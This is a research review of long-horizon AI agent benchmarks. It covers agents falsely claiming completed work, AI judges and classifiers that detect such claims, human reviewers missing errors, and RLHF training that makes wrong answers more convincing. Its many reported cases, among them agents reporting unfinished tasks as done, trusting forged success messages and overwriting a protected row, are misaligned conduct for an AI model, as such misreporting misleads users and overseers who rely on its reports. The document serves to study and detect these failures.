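The purchase-order task in *OSWorld 2.0* shows several of these failures together. An accountant asks the agent to fill in the month's purchase order form. The teams' requests are in a workbook, and the manager has posted rules about budgets, vendors and dates in a chat channel. While the agent works, the manager makes an exception for a camera, then raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different approved vendor. Approval for a colleague's Salesforce request also arrives late. An agent that read the channel only once would submit a form that followed outdated rules, even if it made no mistakes after that.

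Three agents failed this task in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook's structure intact but missed the Salesforce approval. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. MiniMax M3 found most of the early rules and some of the corrections, but it listed rejected requests on the form, changed the protected row, and also missed the Salesforce approval.

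Agents also drop requirements in the original instruction, such as a file format or a naming rule. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of failures on long tasks, describes agents that understand the main action but lose a condition attached to it, such as one introduced by "except" or "only if". Each step then looks reasonable, and the error may not show up until much later, when it is hard to fix.

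When information is missing altogether, agents often guess or carry on without it. In a visa task, the applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000 but the programme costs $18,000. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped and asked the user for a new certificate, while weaker agents submitted the application without the evidence it needed. Only six of the 108 tasks test this behaviour, too few to show how common it is.

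Other failures occur because the agent does not check its work. On *SaaS-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 had to approve an expense claim and enter a matching bill dated 20 March. At step 124 it found that the bill was dated 19 March and opened the form to edit it. It never confirmed that the correction had been saved, and 41 steps later it marked the bill as done on its to-do list. The date was still wrong when the run ended. The run scored 0.80. It also failed one other check, which Shi, Li and colleagues do not count as a mistake by the agent.

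Agents spend little effort on this kind of repair. *OSWorld 2.0* classifies the activity in each five-step window of a run. Recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of every model's budget, and verification took up about 10% overall. *OSWorld 2.0* predicts that more monitoring and self-repair would bring unusually large gains. That is plausible, but the study ran each model only once and did not test the effect of making agents check more. An agent that doesn't notice its errors will spend little time repairing them, and giving it more time for repair wouldn't help much.

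Few of GPT-5.5's failures came from running out of steps. The developers judged that the step or time limit substantially constrained only one of its 108 runs, compared with 26 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 34 for MiniMax M3. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-5.5 completed about as many tasks with 150 steps as with 500.

### Larger tasks and early stops

Short and long tasks usually differ in more than length, which complicates comparisons between them. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks of adjustable size. Each task combines units of business work, such as bookings, document pages or production orders, and later units depend on the results of earlier ones. The tasks cover seven simulated business environments, including finance, logistics and manufacturing. A rule-based program first completes every task, proving it is possible. The workload is the number of tokens in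 that program's tool calls and their results.

Five models each attempted 1,050 tasks in five size bands (5,250 runs in total). Each run allowed somewhat more tool calls than the reference program had needed. A local goal is one unit of work, such as a booking, and a task succeeds only if the agent meets every local goal and a set of final conditions. The table shows averages across the five models. The unfinished-run score is calculated from the two columns before it. The last column gives the share of failed runs with a submitted final answer in which the agent had met less than a quarter of its goals and used less than half of its allowed tool calls.

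| Largest workload in band (tokens) | Local goals met | Tasks completed | Unfinished-run score | Stopped early with little done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 90.4% | 75.5% | 61% | 2.4% |
| 128K | 80.0% | 55.7% | 55% | 5.2% |
| 256K | 71.0% | 43.7% | 49% | 15.3% |
| 512K | 57.5% | 33.6% | 36% | 31.4% |
| 1M | 46.8% | 22.3% | 31% | 54.0% |

In six of the seven environments, agents met more goals on average in the largest size band than in the smallest, but the number of goals per task grew faster. Unfinished runs therefore fell further short as tasks grew.

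Near misses were a minority of failures here, as they were on the command-line benchmark of Li and colleagues. In 656 runs, about 23% of all failures, the agent met at least three-quarters of the local goals but not all of them. Near misses were much more common in some kinds of work. On the largest finance tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash met 85.0% of the goals but completed 6.7% of the tasks, and 21 of its 30 runs failed with at least three-quarters of the goals met. Only 11 of the 5,250 runs met every local goal and then failed on a final condition, so nearly all the failures involved unfinished units of work.

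The most striking result is how early some agents stopped. In one task in the largest workload band, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a final answer after completing 11 of 81 document pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls. The system prompted it to confirm, and it submitted again. In the same band, the median Gemini 3.8 Flash run that ended in a failed final answer had 96.1% of its allowance left. The instructions required agents to report any unfinished work, so an agent that stopped early did not necessarily claim to have finished.

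Li and colleagues found a different pattern on their benchmark, where runs averaged 88.9 minutes against a 90-minute limit. Agents often ran out of time with the work partly done, and when they stopped early, it was often because they had checked their work poorly. More time might help agents that reach the limit, but it would not help an agent that stops with most of its time unused.

Agents that do keep working can use extra calls to finish tasks. Liu and colleagues took 3,374 runs that had hit at least one failure by the time they had used as many calls as the reference program. They compared the work at that point with the work at the end of the full allowance. In the largest band, the share of goals met rose only from 51.2% to 56.9%, but the share of tasks completed rose from 5.3% to 27.4%. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes the opposite, that extra computation raises partial credit but not completion.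 A likely reason for the rise in completion is that agents close to the end used the extra calls to meet the last few requirements, which add little partial credit but are needed to complete the task.

*SkillHorizon* also suggests that agents are better at fixing errors than at finding them. Its environments report when an operation breaks a business rule, and agents fixed 88.7% of these failures in the smallest band and 74.1% in the largest. On *OSWorld 2.0*, by contrast, a form with a wrong but valid date usually looks the same as a correct one. Even a good repair rate isn't enough on a large task. *SkillHorizon* runs with reported failures had about three each in the smallest band and about 20 in the largest, where fixing 74% would still leave about five.

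These rates depend heavily on the software around the model. Liu and colleagues reran 50 finance tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent program, which gave the model more direct access to the business tools and managed its context differently. With the same limit on tool calls, its completion rate rose from 18% to 84%, and the number of unsuccessful final answers fell from 38 to eight. The model was therefore already capable of finishing most of these tasks, but the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

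## How often do agents say they have finished when they have not?

Unfinished work does less harm when the agent reports it as unfinished. Studies from 2026 show that agents often report it as finished, though the rates vary with the work, the model and how researchers count. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, agents reported 52% of their failed steps as complete, and 57% of their completion claims were false. In simulated customer service, where agents succeed much more often, they claimed success in 36% of failures, but only about 7% of those claims were false.

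### Three rates from the same runs

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) covers 9,876 customer-service conversations between agents and simulated customers. The agents handled 8,146 of the requests correctly and failed 1,730. In 616 of the failures, the agent claimed in its last message that it had done what the customer wanted. That is about 36% of the failures and 6% of all conversations.

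| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False claims among failures | 616 / 1,730 | 35.6% |
| False claims among all runs | 616 / 9,876 | 6.2% |
| False claims among completion claims | 616 / (8,146 + 616) | 7.0% |

The last rate assumes that the agents claimed all of their successes, because Advani classified only the closing messages of failed conversations. The assumption has little effect on the rate. If the agents had claimed 80% of their successes, about 9% of claims would be false instead of 7%.

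The rate among failures describes how an agent behaves when it fails. A customer who has just read that a refund is on its way doesn't know whether the agent failed, so the more useful figure for them is claim precision, the share of claims that are true. Claim precision depends heavily on the completion rate. Suppose an agent completes a share $C$ of its tasks, claims all of those, and also claims a share $f$ of its failures. Then

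$$\text{claim precision} = \frac{C}{C + (1-C)\,f}$$

If an agent completes 20 of 100 tasks and claims success on three quarters of the other 80, it makes 20 true claims and 60 false ones, so only a quarter of its claims are true. The best agent on *OSWorld 2.0* completed 20.6% of its tasks in June, and Advani found agents claiming success in three quarters of their failures on a second benchmark. These rates come from different agents doing different work, so the result is only an illustration. If the agent completed 82.5% of its tasks, as the customer-service agents did, and still claimed success in three quarters of its failures, 86% of its claims would be true. An agent that completed only 20% of its tasks would have to claim success in fewer than 3% of its failures for 90% of its claims to be true.

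An agent's claims that it has finished are informative only to the extent that claim precision, the share of those claims that are true, exceeds the share of all tasks it completes, since it could match that completion rate just by claiming to have finished every task.

### Customer service and everyday apps

Advani took the conversations from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, the successor to Yao and colleagues' τ-bench. Eight models handled requests for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, and a program compared the final records with those each task required. In one kind of false claim, the agent tells the customer it has refunded $686 to their card, but the database shows no refund.

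The closing messages of the failed conversations were classified by matching text patterns. A message counted as a false claim if it contained phrases indicating success and none indicating failure or handover. Another 753 conversations ended with an admission, a transfer to a human or an open question, and 361 were unclear. Human labels agreed with this classification on 91.5% of a sample of 200. The unclear cases add more uncertainty than the mislabelled ones, because counting them all as false claims would raise the rate among failures from 36% to 56%.

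False claims made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records. They made up 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also act and check whether the problem was solved. A second party who can check the result may prevent false claims, or at least keep the conversation going until the agent corrects them. But the 3% rests on only 15 conversations, telecom differs from the other two domains in other ways, and Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis.

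The models differed even more than the domains did. GPT-5.2 made false claims in 13% of its failures, the two Claude models in about 30–35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it acts, but when it made false claims, it tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated apps for shopping, payments, music and so on, then record either "success" or "fail" in a database, so there is no need to interpret their messages. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded verdict, 75.8% were marked "success". This figure covers older models, such as GPT-4o, and excludes runs that ended without a verdict and agent designs that always record success, so it is a poor guide to how often a current agent would make a false claim. It does show that false claims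 are not just polite closing language.

On AppWorld, agents falsely claimed to have finished in 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. The rate was 94.5% in the music app and 65.2% in the shopping app, perhaps because a missing order is harder to overlook than a missing change to a playlist.

### Finding false claims in the transcript

A common way to monitor agents is to have another language model, an AI judge, read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges with five prompts on about 300 of the customer-service conversations and scored them by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65.

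Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge, scoring 0.64 when the prompt left out the agent's closing message. It scored 0.58 when the message was included. The message seems to have misled the judge with its confident wording more than it helped. Giving the judge a description of the correct outcome raised its score only to 0.63.

Much simpler classifiers did better. Advani trained them on the words and word pairs in each conversation, weighted by rarity, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside the training data. On AppWorld, a classifier that saw only the sequence of commands reached 0.95, largely because an agent's claim of success was usually false when it had read a lot of data and changed nothing.

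These classifiers recognise patterns that go with false claims but do not check the database, so they do poorly on types of conversation they were not trained on. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored below 0.70. When a tenth of the conversations were flagged, the flags caught 72% of the false claims, but half of them were false alarms.

Advani also reports that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge for the same amount of human review. That comparison is unfair to the judge. The published precision and recall imply that false claims made up about 7% of the conversations in the classifier's test but about 45% in the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the conversations in its test could have found only 22% of the false claims. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false claims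 are, so this problem doesn't affect the classifier's lead on that measure.

The judges were also models from 2024 and 2025 that could read only the transcript. Recent judges with access to detailed work records have done considerably better on coding tasks.

### Completion reports on long coding tasks

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested whether agents can keep building on their own code. The benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps that depend on one another. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then upgrades it through four later versions of Lua. Each step has a time limit of two to four hours and its own hidden tests, and a task counts as solved only if every step passes. Nine models attempted each task four times. The strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of steps but solved only 18.5% of tasks, and 38 of the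 69 tasks were not solved by any model.

The researchers sampled 2,157 steps and had Claude Opus 5.5 label the final messages without showing it whether the step had passed or which model had written the message. In 52% of failed steps, agents reported the work complete and named no shortcoming. They named a failing check or a missing feature in 26%, cited the time limit in 3%, and ended with no report in 19%. In passed steps, agents reported completion with no shortcoming 73% of the time.

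Agents passed 35% of all steps and 43% of the steps they claimed to have completed, so they were more likely to claim completion after passing a step than after failing one, but not by much. The table gives the same comparison for the three models with published figures. Its second and third columns are calculated from the shares of steps and claims that failed.

| Model | Steps passed | Claim precision | Failed steps in which the agent named a gap |
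|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57% | 74% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 62% | 52% |
| Grok 4.7 | 14% | 18% | 37% or less |
| All nine models | 35% | 43% | 26% |

The two Claude models had higher claim precision partly because they passed more steps and partly because they reported more of their failures. Grok 4.7's claims of completion were false 82% of the time. Even Claude Opus 5.5 had failed about a quarter of the steps it called complete. One weakness of these figures is that Opus 5.5 labelled its own reports as well as its competitors', though it did so blind.

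Some of the false claims here are about code that works but is too slow. In the 18 tasks that ask the agent to make existing code faster, the agent has to beat the speed of a reference solution, and 88% of failed steps produced correct output but missed that target.

Few of these agents had run out of time. For six of the nine models, the typical failed step used only about a quarter to a third of its budget. Failures then carried over into later steps. Agents passed 70% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14% of those that followed a failed one. Some of that gap exists because certain tasks are harder throughout, but a developer who believes a false claim of completion will also build the next request on faulty code.

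Benchmarks may not represent everyday use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 randomly sampled reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents against records of what the agents had done. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). That figure includes reports with any such claim, even a single wrong number, so it is not the rate of false completion claims. Accuracy figures for a detector tested on the same reports imply that a smaller share of individual claims, about a fifth, were false or unsupported.

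In a separate collection of 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong, 69% overstated how much of the task was done or how well the result worked. The collection probably contains too few errors that are hard to spot, because it includes only claims where a user noticed a problem.

The overstatements often accompany real work. In one conversation, an agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the request that the user wanted updated still showed conflicts. What the agent had checked was true, but it hadn't checked whether that request had been updated.

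Yang and colleagues also tested whether an AI judge can find these claims. They gave GPT-6 Astra each report with the records of the work behind it. When simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. With a guide based on the kinds of error in the challenged reports, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. GPT-6 Astra did much better than Advani's judges, which suggests that his findings should not be extended to newer models that can search detailed records. However, the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, because a coding agent's records usually contain the evidence against a false claim and a customer-service transcript may not.

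A narrower definition can give much lower rates. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, and counted a report as false only if it claimed a completion that the coding agent's own records contradicted. By this definition, six of 42 reports on newly built agents were false, as were three of 19 reports on attempts to improve an existing agent. All nine false reports claimed full completion, and the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted a partial failure. The newly built agents averaged 11 points out of 100 on test cases that their builders had not seen, so a report can agree with everything the coding agent observed and still describe work that fails.

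When builders added features to existing agents, 13 of the 33 modified agents they delivered reported outcomes that their own logs or stored data contradicted.

### Measuring before claiming

Engineering parts are a good test of completion claims because software can measure them exactly. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested four models on 13 written specifications for mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes. The agents wrote code to build each part in computer-aided design (CAD) software, and a program checked its dimensions, hole positions and volume. Under each set of conditions, every model attempted every part three times, for a total of 156 attempts.

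When the agents wrote the code in one go, without running it, they claimed completion in 153 of the 156 attempts, and 55 of those claims were false. In 33 of the 55, the code produced no valid part, which anyone who opened the file would notice. In the other 22, or 14.1% of all attempts, the code produced a valid part that looked finished but was wrong. Rodrigues and colleagues call these silent failures.

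The researchers then let the agents run their code and see measurements of the part, but the agents had to check these against the specification themselves. In one version, an agent could submit new code and claim completion in the same message, before seeing the new part's measurements. In another, the system accepted a claim only after the agent had seen the measurements of its final part. In a third, a planner, a coder and a checker split the work, and the checker decided whether to claim completion.

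| Condition | Correct parts | Claim precision | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 64.1% | 64.1% | 14.1% |
| Measurements available, claims allowed at any time | 64.1% | 67.6% | 9.0% |
| Measurements required before a claim | 77.6% | 96.0% | 3.2% |
| Separate checker decides | 61.5% | 95.5% | 2.6% |

Access to measurements did little by itself. Claim precision improved greatly when agents were required to look at the measurements before making a claim. This rule also raised the share of correct parts, presumably because agents that saw a wrong dimension went back and fixed it. The separate checker achieved almost the same claim precision, but it claimed only 57% of attempts as complete, compared with 81% under the measurement rule, and withheld approval from 11 correct parts.

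This is the best experimental evidence so far that the software around a model affects how truthful its claims are, but the study is small. One ambiguous specification, for an L-shaped bracket, produced 13 of the 31 silent failures across the first, third and fourth conditions. When that task is excluded, the silent-failure rate still fell from 11.1% to 1.4% under the rule. For two of the models, the researchers ran the second condition three months after the third, and the services behind the models may have changed in between.

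### When the screen says "Saved"

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the feedback an agent receives is wrong. They built 519 tasks on copies of seven kinds of website, including a shop and an email service, and ran each task once on the normal site and once with a deliberate fault. In the most common fault, the server reported success but saved nothing, which an agent could discover by reloading the page.

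Six agents that read the text of web pages failed 70% of 504 runs in which they received forged success messages. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for a shopping order, received the forged confirmation and ended the run at the fifth step without looking at the order. It had completed the same task on the normal site.

Agents would probably have failed many of the 504 runs even without the forged messages. They failed about 44% of the full set of tasks on the normal sites and 67% across all kinds of fault, so forged messages were about as harmful as the other faults.

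Across all the faults, 54% to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. Agents use the same action to declare a run finished and to stop and report a problem, so the action is not always a claim of success. Four of the six agents used it in at least 99% of their runs, so it carried almost no information about whether they had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in only about 65% of runs, but still failed more than half of those.

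Agents also make false claims when the software reports its state correctly. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the reservation and tells the guest it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in. ThinkingBox runs 507 business tasks of this kind, in areas such as retail, car insurance and staff support. It compares the final records with those the task requires, and any missing, wrong or additional change fails the run.

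Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran every task 20 times with each model. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts, and its pass^20, the estimated chance of succeeding in all 20, was 47.5%. GPT-5.4 succeeded in almost as many single attempts, 65.4%, but according to Microsoft its pass^20 was only 25.3%. So a user who checks an agent's claim once and finds it true can't assume that its next claim about the same task will be true.

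ThinkingBox gives no rate to compare with Advani's because its published failure categories don't separate false claims from other failures. The categories do show where false claims can arise. On average, 80% of a model's failed runs involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent did not recover, and in some of these it carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10%, the agent changed the records incorrectly, sometimes while reporting success.

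### Why agents make false claims

Agents often check their work against their own understanding of the task. If an agent misreads a requirement and writes a test for it, the test contains the same misreading and the work passes. On *Multi-step SWE*, an agent running on Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two items in an email command to match a test it had written, although the official standard in its workspace gave the opposite order. An agent may also rely on public tests that cover too little. Claude Fable 5.1 built a page-layout program that passed every public test but got the width of some elements wrong. Only two of the public tests covered those elements, compared with 22 of the hidden ones.

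Zeng and colleagues compared failed and successful runs of the same steps and found that the successful agents had usually checked their work against something independent. One Claude Opus 5.5 run built a standard test suite for secure internet connections and fixed the errors it exposed. A failed Gemini 4 Argon run on the same task tested its work against only one existing program. As far as their records show, the agents in these runs believed their claims. The comparison uses selected examples, so it doesn't show what share of false claims begins this way.

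Other agents had evidence that their work was wrong but still claimed to have finished. An agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw an invalid value where the documentation called for zero, accepted it because the earlier version of the code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. In the CAD study, an agent built a cylindrical part whose central hole ran only half the required length. Its final message mentioned this but still claimed the part was done, with a stated confidence of 0.60. Better feedback wouldn't have helped either agent, because each already had the information it needed.

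An agent can also make the opposite mistake and trust a tool's success message that it should have checked. The forged confirmations in the browser study show how far that trust can go, though they are more misleading than most real software. In a more ordinary case, an agent reads too much into a true message. For example, it may take a message that a push succeeded as proof that the code went to the right place.

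Training may encourage all of these habits, but the evidence is thin. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers reward models for correct code and for responses that sound complete, because truthful reporting is harder to measure. They did not test this, and the support they cite is indirect. In one case, a model trained to predict what tools would return learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. But that model was simulating an agent's surroundings, not doing tasks. In another study they cite, judges were hard to fool with persuasive wording alone. Fixed responses that sounded convincing but contained no relevant information won less than 1% of comparisons.

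The way rewards work does make the suggestion plausible. ThinkingBox can also be used for training, with a reward of 1 for a run that passes every check and 0 otherwise. In most of its tasks the checks cover only the records, so an agent that fails gets 0 whether it admits the failure or claims success. This reward neither favours nor discourages false claims. Training on an AI judge's scores could favour them, because in Advani's tests judges consistently rated failures with a confident closing message as more complete than failures that the agent admitted.

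A direct test of whether training affects false completion claims would be to train the same model twice, once with a penalty for such claims and once without, and compare how often each version's completion claims are true at similar completion rates. None of these studies did this. In Advani's data, models falsely claimed completion in 13% to 79% of their failures. That range is consistent with an effect of training, but the models also differ in size, design and ability.

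## Can people tell that the work is unfinished?

People reviewing an agent's work miss many of its errors. In the most direct experiment so far, reviewers accepted almost half of the wrong answers they saw, and a better display made them quicker and more confident but did not help them catch more errors. People do much better when one quick action, such as running a program, exposes the error.

In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). About three-quarters of those asked about checking said they check its output at least some of the time, but a survey can't show how often their checks find mistakes.

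### Why a near miss is harder to judge than a crash

People know at once that something went wrong when a program crashes or a file won't open, but an omission leaves no visible sign. If an agent lists five of the six recipes on a website, the list looks complete, and the reader can find the missing recipe only by repeating the search they gave the agent. The wrong receipt in the expense claim is nearly as hard to spot, because it is a real hotel receipt where a hotel receipt belongs.

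Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental energy people spend working out whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an opinion article based on earlier research, she traces this burden to a problem that cognitive engineer David Woods described in 1985, in which automation takes practical control of the work but a person remains responsible for the result.

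Someone who writes a report generally knows when it is finished, or at least good enough, but someone who checks it has no obvious point at which to stop, because they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Checking can also feel unproductive, because it often finds nothing. Feigh argues that people gradually become less vigilant when automation usually performs well.

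She also cites research showing that people find easily read material more credible. This is a reasonable shortcut with human work, since a colleague who was careful with the layout was probably careful with the figures. It works poorly for an agent's work, because an agent can produce a tidy layout even when the figures are wrong.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) contains some indirect evidence that polish discourages scrutiny. It covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January. In the 1,209 that produced an artifact, such as a document or an app, users gave more detailed instructions but were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts than in the other conversations. Polish may not be the reason, since users may have tested the artifacts outside the conversation or needed less factual precision for that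 kind of work.

### Three studies of people checking an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface that shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

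In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once:

- put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart
- save every tuna appetizer on a recipe website to a file
- work out how much a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes over four visits

Users could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault, the final result was wrong for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

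Most of the errors were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. On the recipe task, the agent usually failed to scroll through the appetizer section, although its heading was on the screen. Many participants looked mainly at the final result, or investigated only when something in it seemed unlikely, which can catch an implausible price but not a missing recipe.

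The second study tested three types of summary of a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a specification. The specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and ticked the requirements the agent had met. Participants correctly assessed 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked explanation and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between summary types, so the ranking is only suggestive. Across all three, participants correctly assessed about half of the wrong answers but more than 90% of the right ones.

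Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which helps explain the difference. A sensible plan is easy to recognise, but it doesn't show whether the agent carried out each step properly.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the standard one, and were asked to spend about five minutes on each answer. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the published averages.

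| Measure | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching an error (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose slightly with the new display only because people rejected fewer right answers. They missed exactly as many errors as before. With the new display, people who missed an error were also more confident, on average, than people who caught one, so a reviewer's confidence did not indicate whether the work was right.

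The ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's record, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick. Such a display repeats the agent's mistakes in a more convincing form. Confident closing messages misled the AI judges in Advani's tests in a similar way.

With only 12 participants, these estimates are rough. The plausible range for the time saved includes zero, and the rise in confidence among people who missed errors is only just distinguishable from zero. People may also miss more errors in ordinary use, since many participants redid the task themselves in a browser and several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life. Each question also had a single answer, whereas a task on *OSWorld 2.0* has about 27 requirements to check.

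### Can training make errors harder to catch?

A 2024 experiment tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, makes a model's errors more convincing. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If people approve of some wrong answers, training can reward whatever made those answers convincing.

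Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. The other model wrote programs. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Training barely improved the share of correct answers and programs, but evaluators accepted many more of the wrong ones.

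| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | predicted judgements of answers and arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | predicted general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a student wrote, even when they passed fewer of the benchmark's tests. Wen and colleagues had rewarded the model for passing easy tests because a pilot study showed that evaluators relied on them.

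Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that supplied the rewards didn't see the passages. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

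Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the two question-answering setups with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, since human evaluators can't read everything. The original experiment still shows that a model can learn to produce errors that are harder for people to catch, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

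The critics accept that training on approval can give a model an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in a released product. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it replied with admiration. But this flattery doesn't show that training on approval teaches agents to hide unfinished work.

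### What happens when failures become rare

Research on visual search suggests another way errors could become harder to catch. When people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, they miss it more often if targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In an early study by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

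Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found no reliable change in how well people could tell targets from other objects, but a large change in how much evidence people needed before they reported a target, averaging 1.8 standard deviations. In one leading theory, people also have a threshold for how long they search before giving up. Professional radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices.

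The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. It was stronger in experiments that told people after every image whether they were right, and reviewers of agents' work seldom get feedback that quickly. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that small studies with weak effects had gone unpublished.

If the effect carries over to agents' work, people would be more likely to miss each remaining failure as agents improved, but the total number missed would not necessarily rise. By Wolfe's figures, people checking 1,000 images would miss 35 targets when half of the images contain one (7% of 500), but only three when 1% do (30% of 10). People would miss more failures in total only if their miss rate rose faster than the agent's failure rate fell.

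The rarity of failures can't be the main problem on the longest tasks yet, because the best agents still fail more than half of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. It is more relevant to the customer-service agents in Advani's data, where about 7% of completion claims were false. Rarity might also matter when someone reviews a single task that the agent almost completed. If the agent failed only one of 27 requirements, a reviewer who checks them all will find nothing wrong 26 times.

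The visual-search experiments did not involve agents' work, so applying their results to it is inference. The closest field evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people over seven months as they repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Between each person's early and late reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period. This looks like declining scrutiny, but the reviewers may also have learned which submissions they could safely accept. The approval figures don't show whether more faults got through.

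*Counting the Bandages* (2026) isolates the effect of expectations in an experiment on AI reviewers. In the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained an error. Reviewers who were told to expect 3% made about seven fewer checks per draft than reviewers who knew the true rate, and they let an error through in 22.5% of the drafts. The reviewers who knew the true rate let none through. All the reviewers were copies of one Claude model, so the result supports the reasoning but isn't direct evidence about people.

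Older research on automation is consistent with this. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the work manually.

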